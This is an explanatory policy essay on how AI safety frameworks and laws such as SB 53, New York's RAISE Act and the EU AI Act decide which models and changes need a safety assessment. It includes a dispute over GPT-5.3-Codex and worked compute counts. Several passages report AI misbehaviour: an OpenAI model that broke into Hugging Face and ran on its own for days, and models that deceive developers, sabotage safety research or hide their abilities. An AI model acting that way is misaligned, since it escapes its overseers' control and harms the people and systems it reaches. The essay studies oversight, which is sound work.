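# Defining which AI models, deployments and changes require a new safety assessment

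## How safety frameworks and laws decide what gets assessed, and when

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it assesses them for severe risks and what it does to limit those risks. Most frameworks cover models that could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or speed up AI development by doing the work of expert AI researchers.

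METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve companies that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

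Nearly all of these rules began as voluntary promises. GovAI, an AI governance research group, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for their legal duties, so one release can fall under two documents with different wording.

The frameworks follow roughly the same steps. They first define a scope, which is the set of models and deployments the rules apply to. A model within the scope is called a covered model. They then define the trigger, which is the fact, event or date that makes a new assessment due. The assessment tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and then somebody decides whether the company may go on training, using or selling the model. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal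 Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can approve or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

A model that falls outside the scope, or that meets none of the triggers, never reaches the tests and safeguards whose quality people tend to argue about. The frameworks also have more gaps on when to assess a model than on safeguards. METR found that all twelve include safeguards for deployed models, but only nine include commitments on when or how often to evaluate. Those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not.

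### The laws and frameworks now in use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for their frontier models. The law identifies these models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP).

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a classification that also depends largely on training compute. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet those duties.

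Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis of a single model between reports if certain conditions hold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 2025) bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of that approach to SB 53 and the EU Code, but OpenAI still calls the *Preparedness Framework* its foundation.

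At the time of METR's survey, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0, from September 2025. The framework is based on "Critical Capability Levels". Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path.

### From pretraining to retirement

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A finer division helps because most of the difficult cases fall within one of those periods or on the border between two.

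Developers begin with pretraining, a very large run in which the model learns from text. Counting the operations in that run gives only a rough idea of how capable the model will be, because better methods get more out of the same amount of computing. Effective compute is meant to correct for this by expressing a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. In Anthropic's example, three times the compute combined with methods three times as efficient gives a ninefold increase in effective compute.

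During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) at one point in the run. An assessment could be due before the run starts, when compute passes a set amount, or at a chosen checkpoint. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, regardless of release plans. OpenAI can hardly know that an unfinished model has reached that threshold without testing it.

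Post-training is all the training that follows the initial pretraining run. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward signal for success, and fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller body of data to produce what is called a fine-tune. Some models come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A single pretraining run can lead to many models, and the one that went through safety tests may not be the one that customers get.

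A model's abilities can change during post-training, and OpenAI names further post-training as something that could undermine an earlier finding that a model's risks were acceptable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now also requires close monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its model Sol. Sol is used here as a reference model, an earlier model that the developer compares with a new one to see whether a trigger applies.

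Any such comparison depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's full abilities. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in its policy's first year, some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If that is right, a model can become more dangerous after its assessment without any change to its weights, because people find better ways to use it.

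Next, the company's own staff start to use the model, before or without its release to outsiders. This is called internal deployment. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), by August Anthropic's researchers were using an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work. It was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Serious incidents can also happen before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was still in testing, and by Constantin's account the company was not monitoring it because it had underestimated what the model could do.

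Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models for this reason. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly deployed model, but it includes an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks, from misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings or from automated research, that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any model that the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition automatically. If staff begin to use a model after the coverage date, Anthropic can leave it for the next report unless it meets the conditions for a separate analysis.

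Many models then go to a few outsiders, perhaps trusted customers or security researchers, before any wider release. The documents define deployment differently, so whether this limited release counts as deployment depends on the document.

OpenAI runs a suite of evaluations on covered models before deployment. Anthropic, by contrast, issues its Risk Reports on a regular schedule rather than with each new model. Its policy requires a separate risk analysis for a public release only when Anthropic determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. This is a self-determined trigger, meaning that it applies only if the developer itself concludes that the condition is met. Such a trigger has some value, since the people who built a model usually know the most about it. But if the company never reaches that conclusion,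 no analysis is required, and outsiders can't tell whether it looked hard and found little or never looked.

After releasing a model, a developer may retrain it slightly, connect it to new tools, loosen a filter or swap in a different checkpoint under the same name. Each change could call for a new assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, or the developer could rely on the earlier one. OpenAI keeps some discretion, saying it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, such as when it releases an updated model. Separately, it decides every six months whether to update the written risk report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, the model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

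A retired model can still count when Anthropic decides whether a new model needs an assessment. Anthropic compares the new model with all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed, including any it has since withdrawn from sale. As that list grows, a new model has to outdo more models before the trigger applies.

### Who might check

A developer can hire outside reviewers to check its work. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review does not cover whether the company judged the risks correctly. Other reviewers read a private version of a Risk Report and comment publicly on its reasoning. Anthropic must arrange this when a report is significantly redacted and covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an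 oversight body, can also request an outside review.

One such review covered part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR reached no firmer conclusion about the threshold even with extensive non-public data. Readers had less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative from a companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

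OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The pilot checks how safe the systems are. Embedded assessors could also look into whether OpenAI assessed each release when its own rules called for it, but only if their job included this.

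Regulators have powers that hired reviewers lack. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of SB 53, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. But to show that a company missed an assessment, a regulator must show that one was due, which depends on the wording of the trigger.

Everyone else works from public documents: the framework, the release notes, and the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks that developers often publish at launch). These are enough to check whether a developer followed some rules. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out, which anyone with the two dates could have worked out. But readers can't use a similar calculation to determine whether a model is "significantly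 more capable" than its predecessors.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield releases a model, Lark 4, in March with a full assessment. In April it takes a late checkpoint of Lark 4 and adds two months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, along with some distillation from a larger model that it has never released. Its engineers use the resulting model for six weeks. In July Larkfield releases it to all customers as Lark 4.1. In a short post, the company reports better programming scores and says it "continues to rely on" the March assessment.

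If Larkfield's policy used Anthropic's wording, a separate analysis would be due only if Larkfield had determined that Lark 4.1 was significantly more capable than the models it had already analyzed publicly. Nothing in the post shows whether anyone at the company considered this. Under OpenAI's wording, Larkfield might run a lighter evaluation for the release, and an update to its risk report could depend on whether the model's capabilities had "materially" changed. A customer reading the post could not tell whether Larkfield had kept its promise. A reviewer with every test score could measure the gain but still not know whether it was large enough to count as significant or material. What would the policy have to specify, and what would Larkfield have to record, for someone outside the company to give a definite answer?

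## What makes a scope or trigger definition checkable

A definition is checkable if two reviewers with the same records, working separately, would agree on whether an assessment was due. It need not be a good definition. A rule that called for an assessment every leap year would pass. But if reviewers can't agree on what a definition requires, nobody can show that a developer broke its promise. The wording has to settle five things:

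1. The thing judged. "Lark 4.1" is a product name, and Larkfield could put different weights behind it next week. A definition might apply to a set of weights, to those weights plus their tools and filters, or to a release to a particular group of users.
2. The reference point. Words like "more" and "changed" compare two things. If Larkfield compares each update only with the one before it, ten small gains may never trigger an assessment. If it compares each update with the last model it fully assessed, they eventually will.
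3. A measurable threshold or a listed event. A phrase such as "notably more capable" needs something countable behind it. In 2024, Anthropic used a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Events are simpler still, since nobody has to measure anything to see that a company has published a model's weights.
4. The clock and the deadline. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model whose risks significantly exceed those it has already analyzed in public. But the 30 days run from the date on which Anthropic determines that this is so. If it took four months to decide, it would still be on time.
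5. The decider and the record. The wording should name a person or body and require a dated note of each decision, with reasons. Decisions that no assessment is needed matter most here, because they leave no test results behind.

Larkfield could have promised a new assessment whenever the training since its last fully assessed model had used more than 2% of that model's training compute or had included a larger model's outputs. It would complete the assessment before giving any customer access to the new weights, and its head of safety would sign a dated note for each release. The 2% figure is invented and might be a poor choice, but two reviewers with the training logs would agree that Lark 4.1 needed an assessment, because Larkfield trained it partly on a larger model's outputs.

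### Vague, ambiguous and self-determined wording

The trigger "significantly more capable" is vague because some models clearly meet it, some clearly don't, and others are borderline. Two reviewers could accept every test score for a borderline model and still disagree about whether it meets the trigger, so more testing wouldn't settle the disagreement. A developer can reduce the borderline cases by setting a numerical threshold or by giving examples of updates that do and don't count.

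An ambiguous phrase has two or more readings, each of which may be precise. A model meets one part of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can develop zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. This could mean that the model has to produce exploits at every level, including the most severe, or that severity doesn't matter. The word "many" in the same sentence is vague rather than ambiguous. A few extra words can fix an ambiguity once someone has noticed it.

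Self-determined triggers have a different problem, which is that they take effect only once the developer determines that the condition is met. More precise language doesn't fix this. Anthropic's trigger for public releases applies to a model "that we determine is" significantly more capable. If Anthropic replaced "significantly more capable" with "at least 20% better on a named test", a new model could score 30% better, and even if every reviewer agreed on the score, no analysis would be due until Anthropic determined that the model met the threshold. Anthropic could fix this by deleting "we determine" or by requiring itself to make and record a determination for every public release.

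Other parts of the policy have the same structure, though who decides varies. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted", one of the two conditions for mandatory outside review, if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. Any one of the four is enough, so the chief executive couldn't overrule the trust's judgment that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides too much.

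OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Naming a decision-maker is better than assigning the decision to no one, but someone still has to notice that coverage is unclear and bring the case to the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without them. The records are internal, though employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

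A reviewer who read those records might be unable to say whether a model's chance of reaching a threshold was "plausible", but could still check that somebody made a decision, when they made it, whether they had the authority, and what evidence they had at the time. These checks can uncover failures, such as a decision dated after the release or one based on tests of an earlier checkpoint. The reviewer can also look for contradictions. If Larkfield told customers that Lark 4.1 was its biggest advance in a year, but noted internally that same week that the model was not significantly more capable, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

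OpenAI has partly documented one such decision in public. On August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to receive that designation. Outsiders therefore know who made the decision and when, but they could not have forced it. In July, several experts argued that the models that broke into Hugging Face might already have met the threshold, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions about this.

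### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity evaluations.

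Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A model at the High level was supposed to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group claimed OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place. Under SB 53, breaking the framework could also break the law, with fines that might run into the millions.

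The disputed wording is in one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. According to the risk column, models that can bypass OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists the safeguards, including those against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", but does not mention autonomy.

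| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are due | When a model with High cyber capability is in large-scale internal use | Only when such a model also has long-range autonomy |
| Support in the framework | The list of safeguards sets no autonomy condition | The description of the risk mentions autonomy, and another table links autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards |
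| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Due | Not due, because OpenAI judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy |

OpenAI gave its interpretation in the system card it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

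The layout of the table favors the Midas Project's reading. The safeguard has one condition attached, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added another. But OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity to excuse this release. Ten months earlier, Stein-Perlman (2025), a harsh critic of the company, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and added in a footnote that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

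Even under OpenAI's reading, however, the trigger wouldn't have been checkable. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Its case was also supported by OpenAI's system card, which described "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence doesn't prove that the model had long-range autonomy in the framework's sense, and neither side could settle the matter without a threshold.

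The stricter reading may also have required less than it seems to, because OpenAI's framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can satisfy the misalignment standard. Under either reading, OpenAI might have needed only to show that the model had little autonomy. But the Midas Project's reading would have required OpenAI to show this formally, with evaluations designed for the purpose, rather than rely on its internal monitoring. OpenAI said that this monitoring worked only after the fact and was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

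OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan's July follow-up mentions no ruling or penalty. By then, the models involved in the Hugging Face breach had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI's own reading now required the safeguards. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

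Companies can catch clauses like this one with little effort. Before publishing a framework, they could give the draft and a few invented cases to two people who didn't help write it, and compare their answers.

### The case against precise wording

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, because someone has to decide their content in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because people have to decide what they require in each case. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when similar cases come up often. Major AI releases are fairly rare and differ a lot from one another, so this argument favors standards for them.

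Precise rules are also easier to game. If Larkfield's limit is 2% of training compute, Larkfield can stop at 1.9% or split one update into two. If the threshold is a score on a named test, it can hold back the skills that test measures. Under a standard, a developer can't be sure such tricks will work.

Rules also go out of date, as Anthropic's own policy shows. Its 2023 version relied on evaluations specified in advance, called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, and set a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped all three in 2024. It argued that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Testing every three months had pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over better ones. Anthropic also concluded that its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's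 ability to survive and copy itself without help, was too low to justify the stricter safeguards attached to it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that even a definition full of numbers can be hard to apply. Under version 3.4, models cross the threshold if Anthropic determines that they could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. For this second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

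Here, doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. Gains multiply, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

A reviewer can do that multiplication but can't look up the rate Anthropic "would expect" without AI's help, because that rate is hypothetical. It is also unclear whether "AI progress" means Anthropic's own progress or the whole field's.

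Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026, describing the edits as mostly clarifications with some changes of substance, and again in July. The July revision addressed a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, a chip shortage would now cut that to threefold, and research done by AI restores it to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with having no AI, because ninefold growth would otherwise take two years, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

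### Replies to the objections

Kaplow's argument depends on someone other than the driver deciding what speed was reasonable. Courts do this for legal standards, and their decisions guide later cases. Under a safety framework, the developer writes the standard and usually applies it too. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. Unless developers publish these decisions, outsiders have no past cases to consult, and the standard stays as vague as when it was written. SB 53 could eventually bring such questions before a court, but the public learned little about the law's meaning from the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

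One way to counter gaming is to combine a rule with a standard, as regulators in some older industries do. The standard can then cover risky cases that fall below the rule's threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports use this approach for internal models, combining a general judgment about risk with automatic coverage for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Larkfield could stop at 1.9% to avoid its rule, but it would still have to explain why the standard didn't apply. Splitting an update in two wouldn't avoid the rule if Larkfield counted all the training since its last full assessment.

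A trigger can be precise about when to run an assessment and still leave testers free to replace obsolete methods with the best available. Most of what Anthropic dropped in its 2024 update concerned how to run an assessment. The update kept numerical triggers for when to run one, though it lengthened the interval from three months to six.

Companies can replace an outdated rule much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026 and recorded each change in a public, dated log. But a company could also rewrite an inconvenient rule just before a release, so a reviewer needs the wording that applied on the day of the decision and the reasons for any recent change.

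None of this gives a clean way to measure how much AI is speeding up research, but a developer can at least be precise about the procedure for thresholds that depend on it. Anthropic, for example, could commit to estimating the acceleration on fixed dates, name the person who signs off on the estimate, and record the baseline. Reviewers could then check whether Anthropic made each estimate on time, even if they disagreed about whether progress had doubled.

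A developer can also decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, and Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under rules like these, uncertainty leads to more scrutiny but also to more false alarms, especially once models do so well on the existing tests that the tests can no longer rule anything out.

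## Which models are covered

California, New York and the European Union all use training compute to determine which models their rules cover. Companies mostly describe the scope of their frameworks in words. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is more precise than a word like "frontier", but it can still be hard to apply. Developers now build a model through many training runs, some of them on other models, and the laws don't fully settle which runs count toward the threshold.

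### The legal definitions

SB 53 applies to "frontier models". As the law firm Orrick explained in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), these are general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks and were trained on broad data using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to post-training.

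Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, when it releases the model. It doesn't have to have a safety framework or publish risk assessments.

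New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 threshold, rule about later training and revenue test. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated in the state. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses alongside the other two.

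New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company can therefore be covered from the first day of a training run if it plans to use more than 10^26 operations. The same definition leaves a gap for fine-tunes. If a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that compute, the result is arguably a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the startup itself used too little compute to be a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to report on the model it made.

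The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

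OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no such figure. Its examples of covered deployments include "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, with the older models o1 and o3 as illustrations. It is unclear how far a model can fall behind the best one before it stops being "frontier". But OpenAI couldn't avoid covering a model by keeping its training run below a threshold, and the examples also include distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

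Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model the company has publicly deployed, regardless of size or compute. Anyone can easily check this coverage by comparing a report with the list of models Anthropic sells.

### A worked count

The compute behind the hypothetical Lark 4.1 is hard to count because Larkfield built it from a checkpoint of Lark 4 and trained it partly on the outputs of a larger, unreleased model.

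Developers can estimate the compute in a training run as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with about two used to make the model's prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Running a finished model takes only the two operations used for prediction.

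In this example, Lark 4 has 200 billion weights and the larger model has 600 billion. Two ratios in the table come from real models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. It also reports that generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, an unusually large share.

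| Use of compute | Calculation | Operations (× 10^25) | Running total (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, up to the checkpoint | 6 × 200 billion × 40 trillion tokens | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Reinforcement learning | One-fifth of pretraining | 0.96 | 5.76 |
| Training Lark 4.1 on the larger model's outputs | 6 × 200 billion × 5 trillion tokens | 0.60 | 6.36 |
| Running the larger model to produce those outputs | 2 × 600 billion × 5 trillion tokens | 0.60 | 6.96 |
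| Generating synthetic text for pretraining | One-quarter of pretraining | 1.20 | 8.16 |
| Training the larger model | 6 × 600 billion × 50 trillion tokens | 18.00 | 26.16 |

The wording of the California and New York laws clearly includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training on the larger model's outputs, which add up to 6.36 × 10^25. It doesn't mention the computing that goes into producing training data. Someone could argue that Larkfield "used" this computing to train Lark 4.1, but the total would still be only 8.16 × 10^25. If the larger model's own training also counts, the total rises to 2.6 × 10^26, which makes Lark 4.1 a frontier model.

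The argument for counting the teacher's training is that it largely determines what the student can learn, as Epoch AI points out. But the wording of both laws favors leaving it out, because they count the changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", and the model Larkfield changed was Lark 4.

The history of the New York law also supports leaving it out. The bill that the State Senate and Assembly first passed had a separate clause for models "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause. A court might infer that lawmakers knew how to include distilled models and chose not to, so Larkfield would probably win this dispute.

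Larkfield could then sell Lark 4.1 without publishing any risk assessment. The larger model is also a frontier model, at 1.8 × 10^26 training operations, but a developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model, and Larkfield kept this one for internal use. Customers would see no risk assessment of either model, though New York's regulator would get a confidential summary of any assessment of the larger model's internal use if Larkfield is large enough.

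Lark 4.1 is over the EU threshold however Larkfield counts its training compute. The AI Act's preamble also includes synthetic data generation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. But for a smaller student model, counting the teacher's own training can determine whether the student is over the threshold. If Larkfield distilled Lark 4 into a model with 20 billion weights, using 10 trillion tokens, training the student would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations and producing Lark 4's outputs would take another 4 × 10^24. The total would be about half the threshold without Lark 4's own training, and more than five times the threshold with it.

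### Frontier models below 10^26

Real models fall below California's threshold too. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the figure was much lower in many cases, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that, by McCandlish's account, the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so it is close to the total that SB 53 calls for.

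SB 53's duties for individual frontier models therefore don't apply to most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic's voluntary policy still covers them, but regulators might not be able to enforce it. New York, for example, can penalize a large developer that breaks its own "frontier AI framework". But New York's law defines these frameworks as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as risk from frontier models. If Anthropic broke a promise about a smaller model, it could argue that the promise was not legally part of its framework.

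"Most" implies that at least one Claude model passed 10^26, but Anthropic's statement didn't specify which. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov thought that Mythos and Fable were probably above the threshold, perhaps along with Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 through 4.8 were probably below it. He had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, which would have meant they were covered by the law. He also suggested that Opus 4.8 might have been partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, its legal status could depend on the same question as Lark 4.1's.

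The gap may grow. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its research. He attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments and producing data. SB 53 doesn't count compute used in experiments toward any model's total.

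Nesov's reply illustrates how a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models as methods improve. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods developed since then are three times as efficient, Anthropic could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. That model would be as dangerous as Fable 5 but would not exceed the threshold. The operation count for Fable 5 and the threefold gain are both guesses, but any similar gain in efficiency would have the same effect.

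### Three objections to compute-based rules

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team anticipated much of this in a joint article, where they argued that compute-based rules have three weaknesses.

Some training operations add far more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, with extra training in reasoning that likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. With this training and more time to reason about each question, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 95% on a set of difficult math problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining. A law that counts all operations equally would treat these two uses of compute the same.

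The usual count also leaves out the compute that developers use for distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Distillation can produce a student model with far less compute than its teacher needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

Giving a model tools lets it do more. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a model to programming tools, which makes it much better at programming without further training. OpenAI's o3 also did better with tools than without them.

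Better wording could fix only some of these problems. Lawmakers could require developers to count teachers, synthetic data and reward models. They could also in principle give more weight to operations spent on reasoning, but Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how much each kind of training contributes, so any weights would be close to arbitrary. Tools are a problem for any rule based on the model alone, including one that uses test scores, unless it specifies which tools the model gets during the test.

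### How many models each threshold would cover

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has called for 10^25 since June 2026, 机器之心 reports. It drafted a bill with that threshold, and when the bill circulated in Congress in October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", including startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

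*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence for each range, that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

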